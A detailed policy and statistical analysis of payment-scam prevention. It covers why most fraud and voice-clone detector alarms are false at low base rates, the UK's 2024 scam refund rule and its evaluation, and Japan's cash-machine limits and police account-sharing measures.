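A bank that refuses payments on its own evidence will sometimes refuse genuine ones, just as a voice detector will sometimes flag a real caller. The share of alarms that are correct depends partly on the accuracy of the check, but even more on how rare scams are among the calls or payments it examines.

### Why most alarms are false

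The base rate is the share of all cases that really are scams. Precision is the share of alarms that are real. Suppose a check examines N calls or payments, with base rate b, sensitivity s and false-positive rate f. It raises a real alarm in N × b × s cases and a false one in N × (1 − b) × f cases. Dividing the real alarms by all the alarms removes N:

precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

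A phone company might screen 10 million calls, 100 of which use a cloned voice for fraud. Both numbers are hypothetical, since nobody knows the true share. Suppose the company's detector catches 94.5 per cent of the cloned calls and wrongly flags 5.5 per cent of the others. Those rates would match the average accuracy of the detector in Müller and Choong's listening game, if it made both kinds of mistake equally often. The company's detector would flag 94 or 95 of the cloned calls, along with about 550,000 of the others, so only about 1 alarm in 5,800 would be real.

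Catching more clones hardly helps, because even with a sensitivity of 100 per cent, only 1 alarm in 5,500 would be real. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent, which the best detector achieved on clean clips in the Podonos benchmark, would make about 1 alarm in 100 real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000, the same as the base rate.

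A benchmark of ordinary size is too small to show that a detector's false-positive rate is as low as 1 in 100,000. The Podonos test contains 2,262 genuine clips. A detector that flagged none of them could still have a false-positive rate as high as about 1 in 750, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To establish a rate of 1 in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 genuine calls with no false alarms.

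### The same calculation for bank transfers

Frontier Economics counted an average of 34,700 APP scam transfers a month over Faster Payments in the year from October 2024. Customers made an average of 385 million one-off immediate payments a month over the same period, according to the monthly counts in *Payment Statistics October 2025* (2025) from Pay.UK, which runs the system. About 1 payment in 11,100 was therefore a scam.

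Suppose a bank's software holds half of the scam transfers and 0.1 per cent of the genuine ones. Both rates are assumptions, although some evidence suggests they are roughly right. One large UK bank told Frontier Economics that it detected 53 per cent of scam money in 2025. *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), the Regulatory Policy Committee's opinion on the law that allows longer holds, puts the share of payments that raise a possible fraud alert at 0.04 to 0.24 per cent. That range came from UK Finance, and the government had to correct a spreadsheet error that had greatly overstated the number of alerts.

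On these assumptions, banks would hold about 17,350 scam transfers and 385,000 genuine ones each month, so 1 in 23 held payments would be a scam. That ratio is far better than in the phone example, mainly because the assumed false-positive rate is 55 times lower. With the voice detector's error rates, the payment software would hold 21 million payments a month, and 1 in 650 would be a scam.

Banks can raise precision by checking only the payments where scams are more common. Suppose that 2 per cent of payments are large and go to a new payee, and that 25 per cent of scam transfers fall in this group. About 1 in 890 payments in the group is then a scam. The false-positive rate will be higher there, because a genuine deposit on a house looks more like a scam than a genuine payment for a takeaway. The last row of the table uses an assumed rate of 0.5 per cent.

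| Check | Base rate | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice detector on 10 million calls | 1 in 100,000 | 94.5% | 5.5% | 550,000 | 1 in 5,800 |
| Hold on any of 385 million payments | 1 in 11,100 | 50% | 0.1% | 402,000 | 1 in 23 |
| Hold on large payments to new payees only | 1 in 890 | 50% | 0.5% | 43,000 | 1 in 10 |

The narrower hold delays about a tenth as many genuine payments, but stops only about 4,300 scam transfers a month instead of 17,350. The loss of protection is smaller in money terms. The average scam transfer is £749, and if those the narrower hold stops averaged £2,400, they would account for 80 per cent of the money stolen. It would not help victims of small purchase scams. One firm told Frontier Economics that prevention for small, one-off payments was already "almost non-existent", because alerts on them would overwhelm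 its staff.

The UK base rate probably understates attempted scams. The count of 34,700 covers scams reported within three months of the payment and presumably leaves out most of those that banks stopped. If banks stop about as many as they let through, the share of alarms that are real would roughly double. But the number of payments keeps growing. *Payment Statistics March 2026* (2026) records 449 million one-off immediate payments in that month, 14 per cent more than a year earlier. With the same number of scams and the same error rates, 1 alarm in 27 would be real.

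The false-positive rate has to be assumed because no measured one is available yet. Frontier Economics asked UK firms about friction but got no comparable figures for hold rates, false positives or the number of genuine payments delayed. The best alternative is a pilot described in a May 2024 announcement, *Pay.UK's fraud detection pilot exceeds expectations*. Visa and two other companies trained models on past Faster Payments data from several banks. On average the models detected 40 per cent more fraud, with five false alarms for each real one, so about 1 alarm in 6 was real. If a system caught half of all scams at that ratio, its false-positive rate would be about 0.02 per cent, and the table's figures for the hold would be too pessimistic. But the announcement gives neither the share of fraud caught nor any result from live payments. Card issuers have screened payments for much longer,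 with similar results. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) reports that it was not uncommon for only 1 in 5 of the card transactions they flagged as fraud to be fraudulent.

### How extra signals raise precision

A check can overcome a low base rate by combining several signals. Each independent signal multiplies the odds of a scam by its sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate. Suppose a warning sign appears in 20 per cent of scam transfers and 1 per cent of genuine ones, which multiplies the odds by 20. A payment with one such sign has about a 1 in 560 chance of being a scam. With two independent signs of this strength the chance is about 1 in 29, and with three it is 42 per cent.

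Real signals overlap, which makes the gain from combining them smaller. Someone buying a car may raise a transfer limit, add a payee and send an unusually large sum on the same afternoon, so together those signs are weaker evidence of fraud than three independent ones. A bank learns more from separate sources, such as the sender's habits, the receiving account's history and reports from other banks.

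Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026), in *PixSim*, simulated Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, to measure how much the receiving account's payment history helps detect fraud. They set fraud at about 1 payment in 18,000, the rate of reports that Brazilian banks accept. With data on both the payer and the receiving account, 6.3 per cent of the alerts were real, and the software flagged or blocked 88 per cent of the money at risk. Without the receiving account's payment history, only 2.8 per cent of the alerts were real, and the software caught 43 per cent of the money. The simulated mule accounts are easier to spot than real ones, so the absolute figures are optimistic.

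The software without that history still had the higher AUROC, 0.99 against 0.94. Alerts come only from the few highest scores, and software can have a high AUROC but perform poorly there. A bank choosing between two products by AUROC could therefore buy the worse one.

Banks can also count accounts instead of transactions. In BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*, a joint experiment with the Bank of England on artificial data, 0.04 per cent of transactions were criminal but 1 per cent of accounts were, because each criminal account made many ordinary-looking payments. Banks working alone found 44 per cent of the criminal accounts when they flagged the riskiest 1 per cent. That was about as many accounts as were criminal, so about 44 per cent of the alarms were also correct. When the payment system, which can follow money between banks, added its own warnings, the banks found 12 per cent more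 criminal accounts, or about 49 per cent of the total. The researchers had to invent the laundering networks, and they left out company accounts, which are important in executive impersonation.

A voice detector has fewer independent sources of evidence to combine, since every clip from a call shares the same speaker and line. At the error rates above, an alarm still multiplies the odds that a voice is cloned by about 17, so it would be useful alongside other evidence. If a phone company could identify the most suspicious 1 per cent of calls from their numbers and routing, and half the clones were among them, running the detector only on those calls would raise precision from 1 in 5,800 to about 1 in 120.

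Even then, a clone detector would find only clones, whereas every kind of scam counts towards the base rate for a payment check. If 1 scam transfer in 50 involved AI, and a payment check could detect only those, it would have to find 1 payment in about 555,000.

### What a false alarm costs

Low precision is tolerable if false alarms are cheap. In the table's example, a hold on any payment delays about 22 genuine payments for each scam it stops. The average scam transfer is £749, so the hold is worthwhile if each needless delay costs less than about £34 in staff time and inconvenience. For large payments to new payees, where scams average £2,400, the limit is about £270. Impersonation scams cost an average of £4,500 a case, according to Axiom Economics figures, and the voice detector raises about 5,800 false alarms for each clone it finds, so each false alarm would have to cost less than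 77p. All three limits are generous because they assume that an alarm on a real scam always saves the money, but a persuaded victim may ignore a warning or insist on paying.

Delaying a genuine payment usually does little harm because the payment can still go through later. A missed scam is much harder to reverse. In 2025 Brazil's refund mechanism returned only 9 per cent of the money that banks had accepted as stolen, Zeimarani and colleagues report from central bank data. This difference justifies many false alarms, but some delays do permanent damage, such as when a buyer misses the deadline on a house.

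A false alarm on a call makes people doubt a real caller, who may be a hospital or a relative in trouble. They can easily correct the mistake by hanging up and ringing back on a known number, if they think to. Repeated false alarms also teach people to ignore the warning, so they would probably ignore the one real alarm in thousands too.

Customers seem to accept some interference with their payments. American Banker's *Payment fraud continues to vex consumers and banks* describes a survey of 5,000 US consumers by the research firm Javelin in October 2025. A fifth reported having a card payment declined for suspected fraud in the past year, and 70 per cent of those thought such declines necessary. But a shopper whose card is declined can often pay another way at once, unlike someone whose only bank account is frozen. In the UK, the Financial Ombudsman Service reported relatively few complaints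 about delays, according to Frontier Economics.

Some customers abandon genuine payments when a bank adds a check. One company told Frontier Economics that the share of shoppers completing payments straight from their bank accounts fell by about 10 percentage points after a bank started requiring a card reader for the first payment to each merchant. The company had an interest in lighter rules and the figure covers only one bank, but it fits Akesson and colleagues' experiment, in which the exit buttons that stopped scams also reduced genuine payments. The merchant loses the sale when a shopper gives up, while the bank avoids having to refund a fraudulent payment.

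The UK government's case for longer holds also counted the effects on banks more fully than those on customers. The law lets a bank pause a payment for up to three extra business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and needs time to contact the customer or someone else. The government estimated a net benefit of £87.7 million, £86.3 million of it from banks paying less in refunds. As far as the RPC's summary shows, that estimate did not include a monetary value for delays to genuine payments. The government acknowledged that small businesses may be affected more by delays than large ones. Small businesses can opt out if their bank agrees, but they then lose the protection.

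False alarms can harm older and disabled customers more than others. One firm told Frontier Economics that it concentrated its checks on customers likely to fall for scams, such as elderly people with large balances. This raises the base rate of scams among the payments it checks, but it also means that an honest 80-year-old will have more payments stopped than an honest 30-year-old. A consumer organisation described a scam victim with very limited mobility who relied on online banking and was harmed further by an account freeze. Voice detectors could exclude people who cannot speak and use a device with a synthetic voice, because an accurate detector would flag them on every call.

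The main burden on banks is staff time. If each of the 402,000 monthly alerts in the table took six minutes, the typical review time that Zeimarani and colleagues assume, UK banks would need about 40,000 hours a month, or roughly 300 full-time staff. The industry as a whole could afford that, but real scams take much longer to handle. Firms told Frontier Economics that convincing victims they are being scammed can take several calls, sometimes lasting hours, and that some still refuse to believe it.

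When a bank has too few staff to review alerts, false alarms can cause it to miss scams. Brazilian banks may hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. In a simulation by Zeimarani and colleagues, payments that nobody had reviewed by then went through. Under one simple rule, 52 per cent of alerts expired unreviewed when analysts' hours were spread evenly over the day, compared with 2 per cent when the same hours were matched to the times when payments arrived. Halving the team raised the figure to 77 per cent. With the smaller team, a rule that flagged fewer payments as the queue grew kept expiries at 12 per cent, and fraud losses were about the same.

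Blocking payments automatically saves staff time but makes accuracy much more important. The simulation included a cost of 50 reais plus 2 per cent of the payment for each genuine transfer refused. With accurate scores, the harm from wrong refusals was small compared with the fraud prevented. When the researchers added enough noise to lower the AUROC to 0.70, the rule that blocked the highest-scoring payments refused about 423,000 genuine transfers. The combined cost of fraud and wrong refusals was then 7.8 times the total amount the fraudsters tried to steal.

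## The United Kingdom: making banks pay for scams

A bank's willingness to delay genuine payments depends partly on how much a missed scam costs it. For years, many banks lost little when customers were tricked into authorising payments, because the customers often bore the loss. Since October 2024, UK rules have required banks to refund most victims, so British figures can be used to test whether banks stop more scams when they have to pay for the ones they miss.

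### Who pays under the rule

Some UK banks refunded scam victims before they were required to. In May 2019 the industry and consumer groups agreed a voluntary code under which the victim's own bank refunded the loss unless, for example, the customer had ignored a warning. The bank that received the stolen money generally paid nothing. According to Frontier Economics, in 2023 the code's members refunded 68 per cent of the money their customers lost to APP scams. Firms outside the code refunded 17 per cent, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee.

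The reimbursement requirement replaced the code on 7 October 2024. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) wrote the rules for Faster Payments, and the Bank of England wrote similar ones for CHAPS, the system for large same-day transfers. A victim reports the scam to their own bank, which must notify the receiving bank within two hours and normally pay the refund within five business days. The victim's bank can pause the five-day deadline while it asks questions, but it must close the claim within 35 business days. The receiving bank then reimburses the victim's bank for half of the refund. If a victim loses £6,000 and the bank deducts the permitted excess of £100, the victim gets £5,900 and each bank bears £2,950.

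The rule covers individuals, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten staff. These invented cases show where it stops:

| What happened | What the rule entitles the victim to |
|---|---|
| A father sends £4,000 to a UK account after hearing a clone of his daughter's voice | All of it, less an excess of up to £100 |
| A pensioner sends £120,000 to a fake police officer's UK account | Up to £85,000, though the bank may choose to pay more |
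| An investor moves £20,000 to her own account at a cryptocurrency exchange, then sends the coins to a scammer | Nothing |
| A shopper pays £2,000 into a fake seller's account abroad | Nothing |
| A clerk at a large company transfers £1 million after a faked video call | Nothing |
| A real builder does the job badly | Nothing, because this is a civil dispute |

Nobody has to establish whether the criminal used AI, since the father would have the same claim if a human mimic had rung him.

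A bank can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent in ignoring a clear warning, reporting late, withholding information or refusing to involve the police. Customers have 13 months from the last payment to report. The bank can't refuse on grounds of negligence, or deduct the excess, if the customer's vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves. In the first year, banks rejected only about 3 per cent of claims by value for lack of caution, although one firm did so in over 25 per cent of cases and others never did. More than 99 per cent of reimbursable claims fell below the £85,000 cap.

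Refunds still depend heavily on which bank the victim uses. Frontier Economics found that former code members refunded between 48 and 94 per cent of their customers' APP losses, and other firms between 21 and 45 per cent. Some of that gap comes from inconsistent records, and some from losses the rule excludes, such as payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

The equal split raised some banks' liability for outgoing scam payments and lowered others'. A firm that had stayed outside the code went from paying little to paying half of each eligible loss, whether it sent or received the money. A code member that used to refund its customers in full now gets half of that back, so it loses less than before from an outgoing scam payment but much more from a mule account on its own books. Frontier Economics accepts that the rule could have weakened such banks' incentive to stop outgoing scams.

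### More time to investigate

Since October 2024, UK law has also allowed banks, but not required them, to hold a suspicious payment for up to three extra business days. Otherwise, a bank normally has to complete a transfer by the end of the next business day.

One firm outside the old code told Frontier Economics that it had expected the refund rule to raise its losses from a relatively small amount to "15, 20 million" a year, so its chief executive led a review of its fraud controls. The firm built software to hold flagged payments while staff investigate, and it tightened its monitoring of incoming money. Its losses were about 50 per cent below the forecast, although a firm's own forecast is a weak basis for comparison. Half of the 12 firms outside the code reported introducing or changing payment delays since April 2023, compared with 2 of the 11 that already refunded victims.

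### The first-year evaluation

The PSR, which designed the rule, commissioned Frontier Economics to evaluate it. Frontier collected monthly data from 19 firms that handle 95 per cent of Faster Payments and dated each scam by when the victim paid. It compared April to December 2023 with the period after the rule began, excluding the first nine months of 2024, when banks knew the final rules and were preparing for them. To make recent months comparable with earlier ones, it counted only scams that victims reported within six months of paying.

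They then fitted a regression to compare average monthly losses before and after the rule, allowing for the peak in scams every summer. Losses were 21 per cent lower after the rule, a fall of £73 million a year. Because payments were growing, losses fell further as a share of the money sent, by 36 per cent, from £181 to £116 per £1 million. Scam transactions fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, but rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly in low-value scams.

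The rule applied to every firm on the same day, so the regression has no unaffected banks for comparison and can show that losses fell but not why. In the same month, the power to delay payments took effect, as did the last stage of extending payee name checks to smaller firms. Frontier Economics argues that most of the benefit of name checks came earlier, because the largest banks had introduced them by 2020.

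Differences between firms are better evidence about the cause. Before the rule, the firms with the worst records received 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their total payments, as those with the best. The five worst then cut that rate by 52 to 94 per cent, while the five best cut it by 23 per cent at most, and some did not cut it at all. For outgoing scams, the five worst firms cut their rates by 43 to 88 per cent. Firms with more to lose improved more, as one would expect if the prospect of paying refunds drove the change.

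The pattern may have other causes. Firms with an unusually bad record in one period tend to look better in the next even if nothing changes, because bad luck rarely lasts, and this effect is largest at small firms. The worst firms also tended to be outside the old code, and some may have been among the smaller firms that had only recently adopted payee name checks. The regulator's 2020 data suggested that criminals had moved towards firms without the check, so adopting it could have cut incoming scams at those firms. Neither explanation easily accounts for a cut of at least half at all five, and several firms told the researchers that refund costs were behind their spending. One large code member said the 50:50 split had given its fraud team "greater ammunition" when it asked for money to detect mules. The rule probably caused a good part of the fall, but the evaluation doesn't show how much.

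Publicity had much less effect. Since October 2023 the PSR has published tables showing how much fraud each of the largest banking groups sends and receives, and how much it refunds. Most firms discussed the tables only when prompted, and the researchers found no clear sign that customers left the banks with the worst results.

The rule cost firms an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year beyond the refunds, mostly for detecting and preventing fraud. Subtracting this from the £73 million leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. The calculation excludes refunds because they only move losses from victims to banks. Total refunds hardly changed because banks refunded a larger share (65 per cent, up from 54) of a smaller total loss. Criminals keep most of the money whether or not banks refund the victim, as sending banks recovered only 16 per cent of the value of reimbursable claims.

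### Why the banks' own figures went up

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) appeared less than three weeks before the evaluation and pointed the other way. It put APP losses at £576.4 million in 2025, 19 per cent more than in 2024:

| Type of scam | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | £158.1m | £221.5m | +40% |
| Purchase | £98.7m | £118.1m | +20% |
| Advance fee | £35.3m | £58.4m | +65% |
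| Romance | £31.8m | £39.2m | +23% |
| Posing as a bank or the police | £67.9m | £55.5m | −18% |
| Posing as another organisation | £37.2m | £36.9m | −1% |
| Altered invoices | £43.1m | £41.3m | −4% |
| Fake executives | £11.9m | £5.6m | −53% |
| All APP scams | £484.0m | £576.4m | +19% |

The figures in the 2024 column are higher than those UK Finance first published. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* (2025) reported APP losses of just over £450 million for that year and a 20 per cent fall in cases. In the revised series, losses rose 5 per cent in 2024 and cases stayed level. These figures therefore no longer show the improvement that Jagtiani and colleagues cited as a sign that monitoring was working. UK Finance may also revise its newer figures.

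UK Finance and Frontier Economics disagree even on Faster Payments alone. UK Finance's figures for that system rose 21 per cent, from £380.2 million in 2023 to £460.9 million in 2025, while Frontier Economics found a 21 per cent fall. UK Finance's total also includes payments abroad and losses by large companies, which the refund rule does not cover, but that does not explain the disagreement.

The two organisations date scams differently. Suppose someone paid a fake investment fund in November 2023, realised in May 2025 that it was a scam, and had the claim settled in June. UK Finance counts that loss in 2025, when the bank closed the claim. Frontier Economics would assign it to 2023, before the rule, and then leave it out because the victim took more than six months to report it. In a reply issued on the day of the evaluation, UK Finance (2026) said that dating by transaction gives "an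 incomplete picture", particularly of investment and romance scams. Frontier Economics had already argued that investment claims closed in 2025 probably concern payments made before the rule, citing evidence that victims take up to 18 months on average to report these scams.

That average comes from 594 cases at Refundee, a company that represents victims in refund claims. Refundee probably sees more than its share of slow and disputed cases, so 18 months may be too long. If the average is right, investment claims closed in 2025 mostly concern payments made between mid-2023 and mid-2024, before the rule began. Investment scams accounted for £63.4 million of the £92.4 million rise, so the delay could explain about two-thirds of it. The delay is a poor explanation for the extra £42.5 million lost to purchase and advance fee scams, because those victims usually find out when the goods or the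 promised money fail to arrive. UK Finance also says that delay "alone does not account for the rapid rise".

The delay explains much less of the next increase. In the first half of 2026 APP losses reached £316 million, 22 per cent more than a year earlier, and cases rose 25 per cent to 138,345, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Investment scams made up £126.3 million of the losses, compared with £97.7 million of £257.5 million a year earlier, as reported in PYMNTS's *Authorized Push Payment Fraud Losses in UK Rise 12%* (2025). About half of the increase therefore came from other scams, where losses rose 19 per cent. Even for investment scams, an 18-month delay would put the payments between July and December 2024, and the rule was in force for nearly half of that time.

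In Frontier Economics' data, victims had reported 80 per cent of the money lost to scams in April to December 2023 within six months of paying. If the same was true later, claims made more than six months after payment accounted for roughly £52 million of the total for the first half of 2025. These slow claims would have had to more than double in a year to explain the whole £58 million rise. A payment made before the rule would also have been almost 15 months old, at the least, when a claim about it closed in 2026. Most of the money in the 2026 figures must therefore have left victims' accounts while the rule was in force.

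The two sets of figures are consistent if losses from quickly reported scams fell in the rule's first year and then began to rise again. In Frontier Economics' data, the number of scam transactions was already rising by the spring of 2025. Subtracting the first half of 2025 from the full year gives losses of about £319 million for the second half, already at the level of early 2026. Open Banking (2026), which covers only payments that customers start through other companies' apps and websites, also found that fraud in the first quarter of 2026 was above the previous year's level by value, with more frequent and smaller cases.

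Some of the rise may reflect more victims claiming refunds rather than more scams. In January 2025 only 24 per cent of consumers knew about the refund rule, and only about half of APP victims asked for their money back. If more people have learned about the rule since then, banks would receive more claims even with the same number of victims. Counts of closed claims can't separate these causes. Figures grouped by payment date and collected in 2027, once most victims from the first year have come forward, would largely settle what happened to investment scams.

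### Fraud outside the rule

Criminals could respond to the rule by steering victims towards payments it does not cover. Frontier Economics estimates that personal customers lost £60 million to APP scams through international payments in 2025, up from £21 million in 2023. APP payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million. The cryptocurrency figures are rough because the researchers scaled up survey answers from 13 firms that account for 56 per cent of Faster Payments transactions.

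The timing suggests that the rule did not cause all of this. International losses had been steady since 2020, but they nearly doubled in 2024, from £25.9 million to £49.9 million, and reached £69.6 million in 2025, according to UK Finance's figures for all customers. More than half of that rise had happened by the end of 2024, when the rule had been in force for less than three months. Criminals may have been reacting to controls that banks tightened before it took effect, which would still count as displacement. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges had been growing since the second quarter of 2023, before the PSR had settled the final rules.

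In its most cautious calculation, Frontier Economics attributes the entire £39 million rise in international losses to the rule. It also adds £18 million of savings, assuming that slowly reported scams fell as much as the others. This gives a net effect between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. Both adjustments look too large. Many slowly reported scams are investment scams, where losses seem to have grown and where a bank does not have to refund a customer who pays through an exchange. Leaving out the £18 million and attributing half of the £39 million to the rule gives a similar range, from a loss of about £2.5 million to a gain of about £9.5 million. In money alone, the rule roughly broke even in its first year. The calculation does not count the distress avoided by preventing scams, and Frontier Economics estimates that there were about 34,800 fewer cases a year.

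Most firms had already included payments to cryptocurrency exchanges in the data behind the 21 per cent fall, so the growth in those payments should not be subtracted as well. The shift still affects victims, because they can usually claim back £10,000 transferred directly to a scammer but usually can't if they sent it through their own exchange account.

### What would have happened without the rule?

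Frontier Economics considers its £73 million estimate conservative because it assumes that losses would otherwise have stayed at their 2023 level. The researchers expected losses to grow, as people were making more payments online and AI was giving fraudsters better tools, but they could not estimate by how much.

A small difference in the assumed trend in losses can change whether the rule saved more than it cost firms. The £73 million fall is 21 per cent of about £348 million a year, and the two periods are roughly a year and a half apart. If losses would otherwise have grown by 5 per cent a year, the rule saved about £100 million a year. If they would have shrunk by 5 per cent a year, it saved about £47 million, which is no more than the firms' extra costs.

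Past losses are consistent with either assumption. UK Finance's total for authorised push payment (APP) losses fell from £583.2 million in 2021 to £459.7 million in 2023, including a 5 per cent fall in the final year, while voice cloning was getting better and cheaper. The total then rose 5 per cent in 2024, most of which came before the rule took effect.

There is little direct evidence of AI's role in scams. The City of London Police figures, which cover only cases where victims noticed AI, grew about eightfold in a year but were still just £9.6 million. BioCatch, which sells fraud-detection software, writes in a foreword to UK Finance's report that scam attempts at nine UK institutions rose 62 per cent in 2025. If attempts rose that much and losses rose 19 per cent, banks were stopping a larger share, although BioCatch may have counted more attempts partly because its software improved.

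The mix of scams is also inconclusive. Cloned voices and faked video calls should help criminals most when they pose as a chief executive, a bank or the police, but UK losses to those scams fell in 2025. Investment scammers, who can use AI to keep up long conversations, took 40 per cent more. Either AI helps more with long persuasion than with impersonation, or it helps with both and the banks' controls are better at catching impersonators. UK Finance favours an explanation of the second kind, because payee name checks and warnings work better against impersonation than against investment scams. This evidence makes it plausible that AI would have pushed losses higher without the rule, but it does not justify adding anything to the £73 million.

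### Who should pay

Banks mainly complain that they pay for frauds that start elsewhere. UK Finance reports that 66 per cent of APP cases in 2025 began online, accounting for 32 per cent of losses, and that half of the remaining cases began with a call or text. In the first half of 2026, online platforms and telecoms networks each accounted for 33 per cent of losses, but only banks have to refund victims. UK Finance wants technology and telecoms companies to contribute financially, online marketplaces to verify sellers and offer secure payment, and Ofcom to impose tougher duties on the platforms that carry the most fraud.

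There is a good economic argument for making platforms bear some of the losses. A platform that removes a fake investment advert protects everyone who would have seen it, while banks have to catch each victim's payment separately. UK Finance says that sharing intelligence in a trial with one large platform raised the detection of fraudulent adverts by 30 per cent. Receiving banks put more effort into finding mule accounts after the refund rule made them liable for half of each refund, which suggests that firms invest in prevention when they bear the losses. Platforms might respond in the same way.

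A rule that divided the bill between platforms would be harder to write, however. Every transfer has one sending bank and one receiving bank, so an equal split is easy to apply. A romance scam may start on a dating site, move to a messaging app and end with phone calls, and the victim may not remember where it began. The figures on where scams start come from victims' own accounts, which UK Finance does not check, and no origin was recorded for 24 per cent of the losses in 2025. Dividing the bill would require better evidence.

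UK Finance also says that refunds are "not stopping the fraud". Losses are rising again, but they fell in the first year, with large cuts at the firms with the worst records. The burden varies a good deal between firms. Frontier Economics estimates that annual refund costs fell by £14 million at one firm and rose by £18 million at another, and that the increase at one firm equalled 2.6 per cent of its revenue.

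The consumer group Which? has prioritised refunds for victims. Before the rule took effect, it urged the regulator not to "give in to industry pressure" to weaken it, and in 2025 it called on ministers to "stand firm on protecting scam victims". The PSR can cite the evaluation, which found net benefits in the first year (Regulation Tomorrow, *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, 2026). But the PSR had not asked Frontier Economics whether a different policy would have worked better, so the evaluation does not address the banks' argument about platforms.

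The next formal step is a consultation due in December 2026. Charging platforms need not cost victims anything. The victim's bank could still pay the refund within five days and then recover a share from the platform, as it already does from the receiving bank.

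## Japan: cash-machine limits, call blocking and shared account data

Japan has relied more on blocking the ways scammers reach people and collect money than on making banks pay for scams. Banks limit older customers' transfers at cash machines, phone companies block international calls for households that ask, and police have just begun sending banks a national list of accounts that received stolen money. Criminals can try another method when one is blocked, and Japanese police records are detailed enough to trace some of these shifts.

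### Losses since 2014

Special fraud is the police category for scams that deceive victims remotely, mostly by phone, and take their money or bank cards. In 2026 police added social-media investment and romance scams, which they had counted separately since 2023. The table uses National Police Agency figures and keeps the two groups separate.

| Year | Special fraud, old definition | Social-media investment and romance scams |
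|---|---|---|
| 2014 | ¥56.6bn | – |
| 2015 | ¥48.2bn | – |
| 2016 | ¥40.8bn | – |
| 2017 | ¥39.5bn | – |
| 2018 | ¥38.3bn | – |
| 2019 | ¥31.6bn | – |
| 2020 | ¥28.5bn | – |
| 2021 | ¥28.2bn | – |
| 2022 | ¥37.1bn | – |
| 2023 | ¥45.3bn | ¥45.5bn |
| 2024 | ¥71.9bn | ¥127.2bn |
| 2025 | ¥142.3bn | ¥183.4bn |
| January–September 2026 | ¥125.3bn | ¥135.8bn |

The last row uses provisional totals from 日本時事新聞's *詐欺の振込先口座の情報、警察庁が30金融機関に一元提供へ 9日開始、振り込んだ客に警察が接触* (2026), a news site's summary of police documents.

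Losses to the older kinds of special fraud halved between 2014 and 2021, then grew fivefold over the next four years. Scammers posing as police officers took ¥100.5 billion in 2025, about 70 per cent of that year's total. They typically claim that the victim's bank account or phone contract has turned up in a criminal investigation. According to The Japan Times (2025), most of these scams start with an international phone call and continue on social media, where the "officer" tells the victim to avoid arrest by transferring all their savings online to be checked.

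Growth in losses slowed sharply in the autumn of 2026. At the end of August, losses from both kinds of fraud were ¥58.8 billion higher than a year earlier, but by the end of September they were only ¥48.4 billion higher. That implies losses of about ¥25 billion in September 2026 and ¥35 billion in September 2025, though corrections to earlier months may account for some of the difference. By the end of October the year's total was ¥286.4 billion, according to police tables reproduced on the Japanese blog FORSMILE. At October's pace, the 2026 total would exceed the 2025 record by only 3 or 4 per cent.

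Investment scams on social media explain much of the slowdown. Police recorded 1,084 cases in January and 483 in September. FORSMILE's *【SNSで「投資の話」を持ちかけられたら】広告だけでなく、投稿やDMからも始まる* (2026) takes figures from a police chart of how the victims first met the scammer. Cases that began with an advert fell from 434 to 106, or from 40.0 to 21.9 per cent of the total, and those that began with a post or direct message fell from 565 to 356. Most of the lost advert cases therefore did not reappear elsewhere on social media. The chart does not show why adverts became less effective.

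### How victims hand over the money

About 57 per cent of the money lost to special fraud is sent by bank transfer, according to the National Police Agency, which does not say what period the figure covers. The Metropolitan Police Department's *令和８年上半期における特殊詐欺の認知・検挙状況等について* (2026) gives more detail for Tokyo in the first half of 2026, when losses there rose 46 per cent to ¥34.5 billion. Tokyo accounted for about a sixth of national losses in 2025.

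| How the money left | Losses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Online banking | ¥16.5bn | 47.9% |
| Cryptocurrency | ¥7.8bn | 22.6% |
| Transfer at a cash machine or counter | ¥4.5bn | 13.0% |
| Cash or gold handed over in person | ¥4.5bn | 13.0% |
| Bank cards, post, electronic money and other | ¥1.2bn | 3.4% |

Victims who used online banking or cryptocurrency accounted for 70 per cent of the losses, and neither method involves a cash machine or a clerk. The 146 cases in which the victim lost at least ¥50 million were fewer than one in twenty of the total but made up 47 per cent of the losses.

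The Tokyo report gives this breakdown for only one half-year, so it cannot show how much money moved between methods. In Hyogo, the prefecture west of Osaka, Hyogo Prefectural Police (2026) did record a sharp rise in losses through online banking in 2025, when special fraud losses there grew from about ¥3.3 billion to ¥8.6 billion.

### Limits at the cash machine

Banks introduced cash-machine limits mainly because of the refund scam. A caller posing as a council official tells an older person that they are due a refund of medical costs, sends them to a cash machine and dictates which buttons to press. The victim believes they are collecting the refund but is transferring money out of their own account.

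In late 2016, co-operative banks in Aichi Prefecture began to block cash-machine transfers by customers aged 70 or over who had not made one for several years. Banks elsewhere followed, and some set a low daily limit instead of blocking transfers completely. The condition about past use limits the inconvenience, since a pensioner who pays the rent by machine every month is not affected.

Osaka Prefecture went further on 1 August 2025, when it began forbidding people aged 65 or over to talk on a mobile phone while using a cash machine. The ordinance carries no penalty, but it gives bank staff and bystanders a reason to interrupt. Criminals can't easily run the refund scam without these calls, because most victims need instructions to complete the transfer.

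The first limits may have worked for a while. Police recorded about 3,700 refund scams in 2016 and about 1,900 in 2018, as banks across the country were adopting the limits. The number then rose to about 4,000 in 2021 and was 3,179 in 2025.

Some criminals seem to have switched to stealing bank cards. In one version, a visitor posing as a police officer or bank employee has the victim put their card and PIN in an envelope, sends them to fetch a seal to stamp it with, and swaps the envelope for another. The thief then withdraws cash, which a limit on transfers does not prevent. Police recorded about 3,800 of these thefts in 2019, nearly three times as many as in 2018. The timing fits a shift from transfer fraud to card theft, and both target elderly people. However, police only began counting card swaps separately in 2018, so better recording may explain some of the rise. Banks adopted the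 limits at different times, so comparing prefectures where they acted early with those where they acted late would be a much better test than national totals.

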